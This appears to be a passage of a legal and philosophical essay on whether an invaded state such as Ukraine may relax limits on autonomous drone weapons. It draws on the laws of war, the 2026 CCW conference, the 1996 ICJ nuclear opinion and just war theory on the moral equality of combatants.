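# Whether an invaded state may relax limits on autonomous weapons that bind its attacker

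## What limits on autonomous weapons are at stake?

Russia began a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and small armed drones have since become some of the most important weapons on both sides. A pilot usually steers the drone over a radio link while watching its video feed. Both armies jam these links by broadcasting noise on the frequencies the drones use, and a drone that loses its link before the strike will often miss. Ukraine also has fewer soldiers than Russia and cannot match its number of pilots. A drone that found and attacked targets without a pilot would ease both problems, and Ukrainian officials and companies are working to develop one.

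Many governments, the Red Cross and the UN Secretary-General want binding law to restrict autonomous weapons, because no person decides on each attack. Ukraine's position raises the question of whether an invaded state may set such restrictions aside because it is fighting for survival, while they still bind its invader. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, addressed this in *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, an August 2026 article from UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government-backed outlet: "When facing an existential threat, you will use whatever means possible." That is hard to dispute as a forecast of what states will do, but whether they may do it depends first on what the restrictions are and who made them.

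International law has two separate sets of rules about war. *Jus ad bellum* covers when a state may go to war, and its central rule is the UN Charter's ban on attacking other states, with an exception for self-defence. *Jus in bello*, also called the law of war or international humanitarian law, covers how the parties fight, whoever started the war. The terms "aggressor", for a state that launches an unlawful armed attack, and "defender", for the state that resists it, belong to *jus ad bellum*. In *jus in bello*, an "attack" is any act of violence against the enemy, so a defender's soldiers also carry out attacks and must follow the rules on them.

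Distinction is the rule that soldiers may direct attacks only at combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Geneva Call's *Guidelines & Key Issues* (2025), a booklet for Ukraine's armed forces from a Geneva humanitarian organisation, applies both rules to drones and adds that a crew in doubt about a target must suspend the attack until it has checked. Following these rules takes judgement about a particular place and moment, because a figure with a rifle may be a soldier, a soldier trying to surrender, or a farmer guarding his animals.

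### A ladder of relaxation

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Most governments and campaigners use some version of this definition. The philosophers Lundgren and Wood point out in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that missile-interception systems, anti-radiation missiles (which home in on radar signals) and even landmines have met it for decades. So a defender usually has to decide how far to remove human decisions from attacks, and for which targets, rather than whether to have autonomous weapons at all.

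1. Homing on a chosen target. A person finds a target on the video feed and marks it, and software steers the drone for the last stretch even if the link fails. dev.ua's *The Armed Forces of Ukraine approved the concept of using AI* describes Ukrainian drones that keep a moving target in view in this way, without constant manual input.
2. Human approval. Software detects and classifies possible targets, and a person confirms each one before the attack. Military writers speak of a human "in the loop".
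3. Interrupt-only supervision. Software selects and attacks, while a person watches and can stop it. This is a human "on the loop", whose silence counts as consent.
4. Free hunting in a set area. A person fixes the area, the time window and the kind of target, then launches. The drone attacks whatever its software matches to that description, and nobody sees or can stop the individual attack.

Autonomous weapons start at rung 3. The US Defense Department's definition, which Lundgren and Wood quote, explicitly includes weapons whose operators can override them. But the boundaries of the lower rungs are blurry. If software at rung 1 loses the marked truck behind smoke and locks onto another vehicle, no person chose what the drone hits. Approval at rung 2 may also involve little human judgment. Hoskins dismisses the human in the loop as "a nonsensical argument" because operators are under constant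 pressure to defer to the software's speed and authority.

Ukraine's two problems, a shortage of pilots and jamming, push it towards different rungs. Interrupt-only supervision eases the shortage because one person can watch several drones at once. It doesn't help against jamming, because an order to stop needs a working link just as an approval does. If the link fails before a pilot has marked a target, the drone can either abandon its mission or operate at rung 4.

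A weapon's rung does not by itself determine how dangerous it is. Rung 4 interceptors that attack only incoming drones above empty fields endanger few people, but rung 4 drones that look for soldiers on foot near a village endanger more. Several of the proposals below draw their line between these two kinds of weapon.

### Who made the limits, and who can change them

Autonomy limits are legal, military or company rules that require human judgement or approval before a weapon attacks, or that ban some autonomous weapons outright. The general law of war also binds every party to a conflict and applies to every weapon. It has no specific rule on autonomy; Geneva Call notes that neither treaties nor customary law explicitly regulates autonomous decision-making by drones. But Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires its parties to review the legality of new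 weapons. Some governments think this law is enough, but many more want specific rules as well.

National policy consists of limits that a government sets for its own forces. The best-known example is US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which was first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The revision was still in force in August 2026, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). The directive does not ban attacks without human approval, though people often think it does. Its core requirement is that commanders and operators be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when force is used. "Appropriate" is vague enough that the article's author, Gerald Mako, urged Washington to spell out when humans may leave the loop. The directive also requires testing, and people must be able to intervene if a weapon starts to operate in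 unintended ways, according to AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, an entry in a database of AI policies. Under this policy, a US commander could operate on rung 3, and on rung 4 if the weapon passed its reviews.

The proposed treaty rules are stricter, but none is in force. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called on states to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. Since 2021 it has proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects their users cannot sufficiently predict, and limiting where, for how long and against what armies may use the rest. Edwards (2026) reported in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, has asked for much the same bans. His wording covers weapons that target people "whether by design or in practice",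 which would plainly include drones that hunt infantry and might include drones that hunt trucks, since trucks have drivers.

The UN drafts come from a group of government experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), the group's December draft, defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The experts' 2026 definition adds "in a way that results in loss of life". Lundgren and Wood find even that too broad, because debris from an intercepted missile can kill people on the ground.

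Defining autonomy too narrowly can also make a limit meaningless. Lundgren and Wood give the example of British doctrine from 2017, which reserved "autonomous" for systems that understand "higher-level intent and direction". Under that definition, the British defence ministry could declare that it had no fully autonomous weapons and wanted none. Britain has since softened the definition, but any state that promises to avoid the highest levels of autonomy could define those levels just as narrowly.

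Companies, for their part, can refuse to supply drones or software for attacks without human approval, or forbid such use in their contracts.

What a defender has to justify depends on which kind of limit it wants to relax. Any government, including the aggressor's, can rewrite its own policy at will, so Ukraine needs nobody's permission to relax its own ministry's rules, although it may still need good reasons. A company's terms bind only its customers, who risk losing the supply if they break them. Ukraine cannot change the general law of war. If drones at rung 4 cannot tell soldiers from civilians in a given town, sending them there is unlawful even if the ministry allows it. A defender's exemption, a rule that lets only a defender relax autonomy limits, would make a legal difference only to limits that bind both sides. At present those are the general rules of *jus in bello*, though a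 treaty might one day add others.

### Which rules Ukraine has

UNITED24 Media reported that the current rules of Ukraine's defence ministry prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify targets in the final stages of interception. The same article reported that Ukraine has no official policy or framework on deploying AI-driven autonomous weapons. Both statements can be true if the prohibition is a working rule of the ministry and Ukraine has no dedicated public regulation like the American one. The identifiable documents suggest that this is the case.

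The binding documents are general. Order No. 164 of the Ministry of Defence, dated 23 March 2017, approved an instruction on applying humanitarian law in the armed forces. A doctrine on unmanned systems followed on 1 January 2024, and its definition includes systems that perform tasks autonomously. Geneva Call lists both documents and warns that the lack of clear regulations on drone use creates a risk of violations.

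Its own booklet comes closest to a code on autonomy, but the booklet's rules are only recommendations. They would keep both the selection of the target and the moment of attack under "meaningful human control", with the operator making the final decision. A drone that lost its link would switch to a safe mode, by flying home, shutting down or neutralising itself. It therefore could not continue its attack without a link, which is what makes rung 4 attractive under jamming. The booklet also has loopholes. It would bar autonomous drones from densely populated areas except in cases of imperative military necessity, such as defence against attacks. This means defence in the tactical sense, so a Russian unit under fire could invoke the exception as easily as a Ukrainian one. The launch checklist also lets a superior commander authorise a launch when some points remain unconfirmed.

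In 2026 the armed forces also approved a Concept of the Use of AI. Officers announced it along with new units that test AI at the front, and dev.ua reported the announcement without mentioning any rule on human approval.

The evidence for the ministry's prohibition comes from press reports, which name no document and disagree on the wording. Small Wars Journal describes a ban on using AI during the final stage of interception. Taken literally, that would forbid homing on a chosen target, which Ukrainian units practise openly, so UNITED24 Media's version is more credible. A speaker who had talked with several branches of the military told GZERO Media (2025) that keeping a human in the loop was "almost an official position" because the software made too many mistakes and the soldiers did not trust it. A limit based on these practical concerns weakens as the software improves.

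Ukrainian policy is moving toward higher rungs of autonomy. Officials led by Kyrylo Budanov, long the head of military intelligence, announced plans for combat systems that identify targets independently, according to OECD's *Ukraine Plans AI-Driven Autonomous Combat Systems for Battlefield Use* (2026). UNN's *The Cabinet of Ministers allowed training AI for drones on combat data* reports that the cabinet has allowed developers to train drone software on real combat data, and that Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, described the government's task as raising the autonomy of drones and other systems. A Ukrainian drone developer says a 2024 test reached rung 4.

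### The Geneva conference of November 2026

A rule specific to autonomous weapons that bound both Russia and Ukraine would require a treaty. The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) discussed one at their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. They decide by consensus, so any party can block an agreement.

Since 2024, experts from the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) had worked under a mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". By September, more than 70 states were ready to negotiate on the resulting text (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The UN General Assembly had urged the parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland,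 Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed to launch negotiations (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). About 100 countries backed binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them (Reuters, *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028*, 2026).

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording of the mandate changed during the talks. The majority wanted to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, other delegations had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft mandate was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and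 "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both had been removed. The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it will be legally binding.

Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, and relies partly on corridor talk, but the news agencies confirm his main points, including the verb "elaborate", the 2028 target and Russia's resistance. The American role is less clear. According to the Swissinfo summary in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026), Washington opposed a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban. Løvold reports that it weakened the text alongside Russia, but Russia made the last-minute objections to particular words. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the meeting, called the result a significant step forward. Even if that is right, Russia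 keeps a veto over whatever comes next, so exempting a defender such as Ukraine in a CCW treaty would need Russia's consent.

The news reports do not list Ukraine among either the sponsors of negotiations or the objectors. In an earlier submission to the UN on military AI, Ukraine stated that it develops and uses such technology exclusively for self-defence under the UN Charter. The submission also lists dangers, including the emergence of fully autonomous weapons that operate without human intervention, the loss of human control over critical military processes, and the lack of any multilateral framework against the spread of AI weapons. Ukraine did not ask in that submission for looser rules than its attacker's.

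## Why do the laws of war bind the invaded state as tightly as the invader?

*Jus in bello*, the law governing conduct in war, binds both sides identically, whatever the cause of the war. A request by Ukraine for looser rules than Russia's would have conflicted with this principle, called equal application. It appears in the preamble to Additional Protocol I, to which both states are parties. States must apply the Protocol and the Geneva Conventions in full to everyone these treaties protect, "without any adverse distinction" based on how the war began or what each party claims to be fighting for. The preamble also states that nothing in these treaties authorises aggression. Russia's invasion would therefore remain illegal even if every Russian soldier obeyed the rules on conduct, and Ukraine's right to resist does not permit its soldiers to break them.

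In *On a Differential Law of War* (2011), the Harvard lawyer Gabriella Blum traces the principle to Hugo Grotius and Alberico Gentili, early seventeenth-century jurists who held that some rules of warfare must be obeyed whether or not the cause is just. After the Second World War, an American military tribunal at Nuremberg upheld the principle in the Hostages case, in which Wilhelm List and other German generals were tried for reprisal killings and destruction in occupied Greece, Yugoslavia, Albania and Norway. The prosecution argued that Germany's attacks on Yugoslavia and Greece were criminal, so the occupiers had gained no rights there and the population owed them no duties. The judges agreed that the attacks were criminal but rejected the conclusion. According to the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Hostages Trial* (1949), they found that international law makes no distinction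 between a lawful and an unlawful occupant, and they quoted a standard textbook's statement that the same rules hold "whatever may be the cause of a war that has broken out".

That ruling went badly for the victims of aggression. The evidence did not show that the partisans in the case wore a recognisable emblem or carried their weapons openly, so the judges held that the Germans committed no crime by killing those they captured. They also held that an occupier could shoot hostages as a last resort, under strict conditions. The Fourth Geneva Convention banned hostage-taking in 1949, and that ban also binds both sides.

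Supporters of equal application point first to the people whom the law protects, most of whom had no say in the war. A wounded conscript, a prisoner or a villager near the front is equally helpless whichever government started it. In Ukraine, many of the civilians whom Ukrainian weapons endanger are Ukrainians living under Russian occupation. A more practical reason is reciprocity. An army that expects decent treatment for its own prisoners has a motive to treat enemy prisoners decently, though how strong this motive is in practice is an empirical question. Governments also disagree about who the aggressor is. Russia invoked the right of self-defence in February 2022, so both sides would have claimed the benefit of a rule that favoured defenders from the start. Whether soldiers on the two sides are morally equal is a separate dispute among philosophers.

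The law once formally allowed reciprocity. Blum describes how a state could answer an enemy's violation with a reprisal, a proportionate violation of its own meant to make the enemy comply again. Additional Protocol I banned reprisals against civilians, the wounded and several other protected groups and objects, although a few states, including the United States and Britain, say they keep some right to them. Reprisals against enemy soldiers are still arguably lawful. If Russia broke a future treaty on autonomous weapons, Ukraine might try to justify its own breach as a reprisal. But that right would come from Russia's conduct in the fighting, not from its invasion, so Russia could claim it too if Ukraine broke the treaty first.

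### The plea of necessity

A state can accept that the rules bind both sides equally and still argue that extreme danger suspends them for whoever faces it. Nineteenth-century German military writers developed this argument into a doctrine called *Kriegsraison*, or "reason of war". Its slogan was that *Kriegsraison* comes before *Kriegsmanier*, the customs of war. Under the doctrine, a commander ordinarily had to follow the customs but could drop them when he judged that obeying them would endanger his army or defeat the purpose of the war.

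The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, made a related plea to his parliament on 4 August 1914, as German troops entered Belgium, whose neutrality Prussia had guaranteed by treaty in 1839. He said that Germany was acting in self-defence, that France stood ready to attack through Belgium, and that necessity knows no law. He admitted that the invasion broke international law and promised to make good the wrong once Germany had reached its military aims. His plea concerned the rights of a neutral state rather than conduct in battle. Still, it is an awkward precedent for exempting endangered states, because Germany pleaded self-defence while invading a country that had not attacked it.

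The Hostages judges rejected *Kriegsraison* by name. List had too few troops to control the partisans, and when he asked for more, the German high command refused and demanded harsher measures. In the judgment, which the United Nations War Crimes Commission reprinted, the judges answered that commanders must follow the rules "even if it results in the loss of a battle or even a war". They added that List could have limited his operations or withdrawn if lawful measures failed. A defender may have nowhere to withdraw to, so this part of the reasoning fits an occupier better than it fits Ukraine. But the main holding does not depend on it. The judges held that the Hague Regulations of 1907 override even the most urgent military necessity, except where a particular rule allows for it.

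Another defendant, Lothar Rendulic, benefited from a rule that does allow for military necessity. He had burned the Norwegian province of Finnmark as his army retreated from Soviet forces, who then did not follow as far as he expected. The Regulations forbid destroying enemy property unless "the necessities of war" urgently require it. The judges acquitted him on this charge because, given what he knew at the time, he could honestly have believed that the destruction was urgently necessary. So necessity can excuse a commander under a rule that mentions it, and courts will judge his decision by the facts as they appeared to him.

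The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, dealt with necessity more generally in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. Article 25 lets a state excuse a breach only if the breach was the sole way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger and did not seriously harm an essential interest of the states to which it owed the obligation. The excuse fails if the obligation rules it out or if the state helped to cause the danger. An invaded state might pass most of these tests. But according to the Commission's commentary, some treaties are meant for situations of peril, so their purpose excludes the plea even where their text does not mention it. The Commission also states there that self-defence does not excuse breaches of humanitarian law. A treaty on autonomous weapons would govern war, so a party could probably plead necessity only if the treaty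 expressly allowed it.

### The 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons

The strongest legal authority for an exemption is the International Court of Justice's (1996) advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. The UN General Assembly had asked whether international law permits their threat or use "in any circumstance". But much of the opinion supports applying the same rules to both sides. A weapon that is already unlawful does not become lawful because a state uses it in self-defence (paragraph 39), and force that satisfies the law of self-defence must also satisfy humanitarian law (paragraph 42). The judges called the fundamental humanitarian rules "intransgressible" and applied them to all weapons, including "those of the future".

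The opinion then changes direction in paragraph 96, where the Court invoked "the fundamental right of every State to survival". In paragraph 97 it could not conclude definitively whether it would be lawful or unlawful for a state to use nuclear weapons in "an extreme circumstance of self-defence" that threatens its existence. The formal finding in paragraph 105(2)(E) repeats this, after stating that using nuclear weapons would "generally" be contrary to the law of armed conflict. The judges split seven to seven on the finding, and President Mohammed Bedjaoui's casting vote carried it.

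In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Higgins*, Rosalyn Higgins (1996) argued that the second part left open the possibility that a state fighting for survival might lawfully break humanitarian law. She reasoned that a nuclear attack that complied with both the law of self-defence and humanitarian law would be lawful, so the Court's uncertainty must concern an attack that breaks humanitarian law. Even the nuclear powers had not claimed that such an attack could be lawful.

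A narrower reading is that the judges lacked facts. They had heard arguments that a small nuclear weapon might strike warships at sea or troops in empty country without killing many civilians, and they declined to decide whether that was realistic. This reading fits their unanimous finding that any use of nuclear weapons should comply with humanitarian law. But it does not fully explain their uncertainty, which they also blamed on "the current state of international law".

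The United Nations' *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*, a summary of the judges' opinions, shows that those who voted against the finding did so for opposite reasons, so the tied vote does not mean that half the Court wanted an exception for survival. Judges Koroma and Weeramantry thought nuclear weapons unlawful in every circumstance, and Judge Oda thought the Court should not have answered at all. Judge Guillaume went furthest the other way, arguing that no rule can take away the right of self-defence and that states remain free to act where the law gives no answer. Judge Fleischhauer, who voted for the finding, ranked self-defence and humanitarian law as equals and would have allowed nuclear weapons as a last resort for a state facing destruction.

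Bedjaoui, whose vote decided the matter, denied that the finding allowed even a state whose survival is in question to exempt itself from the intransgressible rules. Judge Ranjeva, who also voted for the finding, wrote that the law of armed conflict applies to victim and aggressor alike. But Koroma warned that the finding would let states disposed to use nuclear weapons judge for themselves whether doing so was legal. Some later lawyers have followed Bedjaoui. According to *Humanitarian Law, Human Security*, the Court recognised no exception for a state whose survival is at stake.

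The opinion would give Ukraine only weak support for autonomous weapons, because the reasons behind it transfer poorly. Its wording does come close to a defender's exemption, since its language about survival is general and only a defender can be in an "extreme circumstance of self-defence". But the Court relied on decades of nuclear deterrence and on the reservations that nuclear powers had attached to treaties without objection. States have no comparable practice of keeping unlawful autonomous weapons in reserve for emergencies. Fleischhauer's argument applies only where self-defence and humanitarian law really conflict, as they do when the weapon that might save a state can hardly ever be used lawfully. Autonomous weapons as a class create no such conflict, since an interceptor that attacks only drones over empty fields breaks no humanitarian rule.

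Guillaume's argument would apply to autonomous weapons, but also to everything else. If no rule may limit self-defence, a desperate defender could use poison gas or shoot prisoners, and the Court plainly rejected that in paragraphs 39 and 42. An advisory opinion also binds nobody, and the Court ended this one by admitting it was uncertain. A government citing it could argue that the law on survival is unsettled for nuclear weapons, but not that the law permits a defender to send drones that cannot tell soldiers from civilians.

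### How far the ordinary rules bend

Rules that bind both sides equally still leave a defender some room to use autonomous weapons. Agata Kleczkowska (2023), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Right to Self-Defence*, finds no legal ground for excluding these weapons from self-defence in advance. On her account, legality depends mainly on how people program the weapon and on when and where they activate it, because nobody can correct it in time after launch. The person who launches it must understand its limits and be able to foresee the possible outcomes, though not exactly which one will occur.

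Additional Protocol I requires attackers to take all "feasible" precautions to spare civilians, which states generally understand to mean those practicable in the circumstances at the time. If jamming cuts every link along a stretch of the front, a person cannot confirm each target at the moment of attack, so the general law cannot require that precaution there. It can still require others, such as a smaller search area, a shorter flight, software that attacks only armoured vehicles, or a different weapon. A commander with plenty of guided shells and a clear view of the target has more feasible alternatives than one who has only drones, so the law requires more of him.

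Proportionality also depends on circumstances, because similar attacks can bring very different military advantages. Stopping a column that is about to cut off a city offers more advantage than destroying the same vehicles in a distant depot. Blum notes that lawyers dispute whether to count only the immediate gain from an attack or its contribution to the whole campaign, and a defender close to defeat would benefit from the wider measure. Higgins thought that only the survival of a state, or the need to spare its people vast suffering, could outweigh the civilian deaths caused by nuclear weapons, and only if no other means could destroy the target. On this view, survival is part of the proportionality test and must still be weighed against civilian lives. The survival argument would rarely help a state justify attacks with small drones, because few single attacks decide whether a state survives.

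Russian commanders can use all of this flexibility too. A Russian unit under Ukrainian jamming has fewer feasible precautions, and a Russian attack can offer a large military advantage even though it serves an unlawful war. The flexibility helps whichever side has fewer alternatives at a given place, which is only sometimes the defender.

### Should obligations differ between enemies?

Blum asks whether the law should openly account for differences in military strength. Borrowing from climate and trade agreements, under which rich countries accept heavier duties than poor ones, she considers holding a strong army like that of the United States to stricter rules than its weaker enemies. Lawmakers could write different rules for each side, for instance by letting the weaker party use a prohibited weapon against a superior enemy. Prosecutors could pursue the stronger side more readily. Or judges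 could apply the same standards, such as proportionality and precautions, more strictly to an army with better technology. She considers the last option the most realistic politically, and notes that many observers believe it already happens to American forces.

One argument behind the climate and trade agreements seems to suit Ukraine well. Under corrective justice, those who caused a harm should bear more of the burden of repairing it, so an aggressor might owe stricter restraint than its victim. But a looser proportionality rule for the defender would place the added burden on civilians near the targets rather than on the government that ordered the invasion. Blum makes the general point that whether such theories carry over to war depends heavily on whether we regard enemy civilians as innocent and equal to our own.

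Her proposal also does not distinguish defender from attacker, because it varies obligations with power and deliberately avoids making them depend on *jus ad bellum*. Iraq, which annexed Kuwait in 1990, was far weaker than the American-led coalition that drove it out, so a rule favouring the weaker side would have favoured the aggressor.

Blum calls the overall humanitarian effect of unequal obligations indeterminate, because weaker parties might exploit the added restraint on their enemies, and the change might make some wars more likely and others less. Kevin Jon Heller, a lawyer who agreed with most of her analysis, added in Opinio Juris' *Response to Blum Published* (2011) that people might not accept judges as legitimate if the judges applied one standard differently to different parties. That problem would be greater if defenders were exempt, because judges would first have to decide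 which side was the aggressor.

### What a defender may relax

Ukraine does not need an exemption to drop its defence ministry's rule that a person must verify each target, because no treaty in force requires human approval as such. If Ukraine joined a treaty that did, it would be bound by that requirement in wartime under the principles described above, unless the treaty provided otherwise.

Ukraine may not relax the rules of distinction and proportionality or the duty to take feasible precautions. Free-hunting drones that look for tanks on a battlefield that civilians have fled might satisfy all three. The same drones, set to attack any truck on a road that farmers still use, would probably violate at least one, and the commander who launched them could not cite the invasion as a defense.

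## Does a just cause change what soldiers may do?

The law holds Ukrainian and Russian commanders to the same rules, but perhaps for practical reasons rather than because the two sides are morally equal. If Russian soldiers lost moral rights by joining the invasion, Ukraine might have a moral case for looser limits even without a legal one. Medieval writers on just war would have accepted that premise. According to Thibault's *Le débat sur l’égalité juridico-morale des combattants*, they generally saw war as a sanction that a wronged party imposes on a wrongdoer, so only one side could be in the right. Lawyers of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries came to see soldiers as agents of their governments, who should not answer for the injustice of the war itself.

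The American political theorist Michael Walzer gave this view its best-known moral defence in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He holds that soldiers on both sides have the same moral right to kill each other, a position known as the moral equality of combatants. As Barry and Christie reconstruct his reasoning in *The Moral Equality of Combatants*, everyone starts with a right not to be attacked. A soldier gives up that right by letting his state make him dangerous, and in exchange he may kill enemy soldiers, who have done the same. He fights as a representative of a political community, so he is responsible for his own conduct but not for his government's decision to go to war. In *It's No Crime to Be a Russian Soldier in Ukraine* (December 2022), Walzer argues that Russian soldiers commit no crime merely by serving in the current war, though he calls refusing to fight commendable. He wants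 soldiers who committed particular crimes to be tried, and writes that "the rest of the soldiers should go home" (quoted in Thibault).

Walzer does not consistently hold that soldiers bear no responsibility for their cause. During the Second World War, General Eisenhower refused to receive a captured German general because he blamed the man for taking part in Hitler's war at all. Walzer sympathises with Eisenhower, and Barry and Christie point out that this is hard to reconcile with his view.

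### The armed intruder

Jeff McMahan, a philosopher at Oxford, is the leading figure in revisionist just war theory, which denies that soldiers fighting for an unjust cause have a moral right to kill those who resist them. In *Just War Theory and the Russia-Ukraine War*, McMahan (2024) imagines a man who enters a family's house with a loaded gun, meaning to hold them captive and perhaps kill some of them. If one of the family picks up a weapon, the intruder is in danger, but nobody would say he may therefore shoot that person in self-defence. McMahan thinks Russian soldiers are in the intruder's position. Many of the Ukrainians they face were civilians in February 2022 and took up arms only because of the invasion.

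Walzer and McMahan disagree about how a person becomes liable, that is, loses the right not to be harmed in a particular way. Walzer thinks posing a danger is enough. McMahan thinks the person must be morally responsible for a threat of unjust harm, so Russian soldiers are liable to attack and Ukrainian soldiers are not. He also denies that a liable person may fight back against the force he is liable to, whereas Walzer thinks soldiers on both sides may. On McMahan's view, nearly all Russian violence in Ukraine is therefore wrong. The exception is force that prevents a wrongful Ukrainian act, such as a missile launch against civilians in Russia.

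Propaganda and coercion make the soldiers less blameworthy but do not make their acts right. In April 2022 McMahan wrote that most Russian soldiers in Ukraine were "murderers – or attempted murderers", but in the 2024 article he applies those words to only some of them.

Walzer's book also compares soldiers who fight willingly to boxers, who consent to their opponent's blows, and describes unwilling soldiers as sharing a common servitude. McMahan's *On the Moral Equality of Combatants* answers both suggestions. People who join the army because their country is invaded have not agreed to let the invaders kill them. Even if they had, the conquest would also harm people who had not consented. Two Roman gladiators can be justified in trying to kill each other, since both would be executed if they refused and their fight affects almost nobody else. But few soldiers face execution for refusing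 to fight, and soldiers who fight for an invader help to subjugate a country.

### What liability does to proportionality

Ukraine's just cause does not free it from moral limits. McMahan tests its war for necessity and proportionality. Necessity requires that fighting be the morally best way to achieve the just aim. Fighting clearly met this test when Russian tanks approached Kyiv, because mass nonviolent resistance would have needed years of preparation. Proportionality requires that the harm not be excessive compared with the just aim, after weighting each by its probability.

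McMahan leaves out harm to people who are liable to it when he judges whether a defence is proportionate, though such harm is still bad. Russian military deaths therefore cannot make Ukraine's defence disproportionate, though he notes that a soldier's liability may depend on how responsible he is and on how many others must die with him to stop the threat. Harm to people who are not liable does count, including harm to Russian civilians whom Ukrainian weapons kill and to people abroad who would starve if the war stopped grain shipments. An aggressor can exploit this by threatening terrible retaliation. McMahan concludes that the risk of nuclear war makes direct NATO intervention disproportionate, and that proportionality may forbid Ukraine to achieve all its just aims.

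McMahan's view changes little for a Ukrainian commander attacking Russian positions, because the legal test of proportionality already leaves out harm to enemy soldiers. It matters more for a Russian commander. The law lets him count the capture of a bridge as an advantage, but McMahan thinks the capture has no moral weight because it serves a conquest.

McMahan's account becomes more permissive if civilians can be liable too. He thinks it is fairer for unavoidable harm to fall on people who bear some responsibility for the situation than on people who bear none. He therefore argues that many Russians were liable to the small burdens of economic sanctions. He also imagines a case in which killing 500 adults who voted for Putin and supported the war would end it, and leaves open whether this would be permissible. A government could abuse this reasoning, and no real attack on a city could kill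 only those adults. In practice, McMahan rejects such attacks except perhaps in the direst circumstances. He says Ukraine's missile strike on the Russian city of Belgorod in December 2023, which killed at least 22 people, was terrorism without moral justification if it was a reprisal.

### Can soldiers on the unjust side be equals after all?

The Israeli philosopher Yitzhak Benbaji bases the equality of soldiers on opposing sides on agreement. A boxer who enters the ring gives up his right not to be hit because he accepts rules that benefit both fighters, and Benbaji thinks the parties to a war tacitly accept its rules in a similar way. *War by Agreement* (2019), which he wrote with Daniel Statman, extends this into an account of the law of war as an agreement between states. States benefit because their armies can respond to an attack without each soldier first judging whether the war is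 just, and soldiers benefit because they need not fear punishment for serving on the wrong side.

Barry and Christie reply that real boxers sign contracts, whereas a state that refused the rules of war would face total war, so its acceptance looks coerced. A defender is also less like a boxer than like someone attacked while picnicking in the ring with his family. McMahan adds that soldiers choosing rules in advance would do better to require everyone to examine their cause before fighting, because this would lead to fewer unjust wars. That depends on soldiers judging their own side reasonably well, which is doubtful. Benbaji's account gives both armies a good reason to keep rules that benefit everyone, but it does not show that a Russian soldier does no wrong to the Ukrainian he kills.

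Uwe Steinhoff's *The Moral Equality of Modern Combatants and the Myth of Justified War* (2012) argues that armies with a just cause also kill bystanders, and that soldiers on the other side may defend those bystanders. Steinhoff rejects the reply that a justified attacker cannot be liable. He points to American civil law, under which a person who kills an innocent out of necessity still owes compensation, while an intended victim who killed that attacker in self-defence would probably owe nothing. McMahan answers that the soldiers could protect their civilians by surrendering. Steinhoff replies that one man's surrender would not stop the war.

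Lang (2012), in *Just Cause, Liability, and the Moral Inequality of Combatants*, discusses a soldier on the unjust side who cannot end the war by surrendering. Such a soldier cannot protect civilians without also helping the unjust cause, because he protects them by killing soldiers who are resisting that cause. Lang thinks he has at most an excuse for fighting.

Steinhoff's argument is strongest for a Russian air-defence crew that shoots down a drone heading for a block of flats in Belgorod. McMahan would also accept this act if the drone attack was wrongful. The argument gives little support to infantry storming a Ukrainian village, because they protect no Russian civilians by doing so. It also gives a defender a reason for restraint, since the more bystanders the defender's weapons kill, the more enemy soldiers have a good reason to shoot back.

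Barry and Christie take an intermediate position. They start from a 1962 New York case in which a man named Young saw two men struggling with a youth, reasonably took it for an assault and went to help the youth. The two men were plain-clothes detectives making an arrest, and one suffered a broken leg. Young acted as people would want a bystander to act, so it seems harsh to say he lost his right not to be harmed. By the same reasoning, an indoctrinated North Korean soldier who reasonably believes his country is under attack may not have lost that right either.

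This equality is limited. In some cases it is wrong to kill either soldier, but neither gains a licence to kill. It is uncertain how many Russian soldiers are exempt in this way. Barry and Christie exempt those with justified false beliefs more readily than those who knowingly do wrong under pressure. But if some are exempt, their deaths count in McMahan's weighing after all, and Ukraine needs another justification for killing them, such as preventing a much greater evil. This view gives the defender fewer permissions than McMahan's does.

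### Removing permissions or adding them

Inequality between the two sides does not by itself entitle the defender to do more than the law now allows. In *The Liability of Ordinary Soldiers for Crimes of Aggression*, Rodin (2007) distinguishes two kinds of unequal rule. Restrictive asymmetry takes away the unjust side's existing permissions, above all its permission to kill enemy soldiers. Permissive asymmetry gives the just side new permissions. The intruder case supports only the restrictive kind, because it gives the family no new right to endanger the neighbours.

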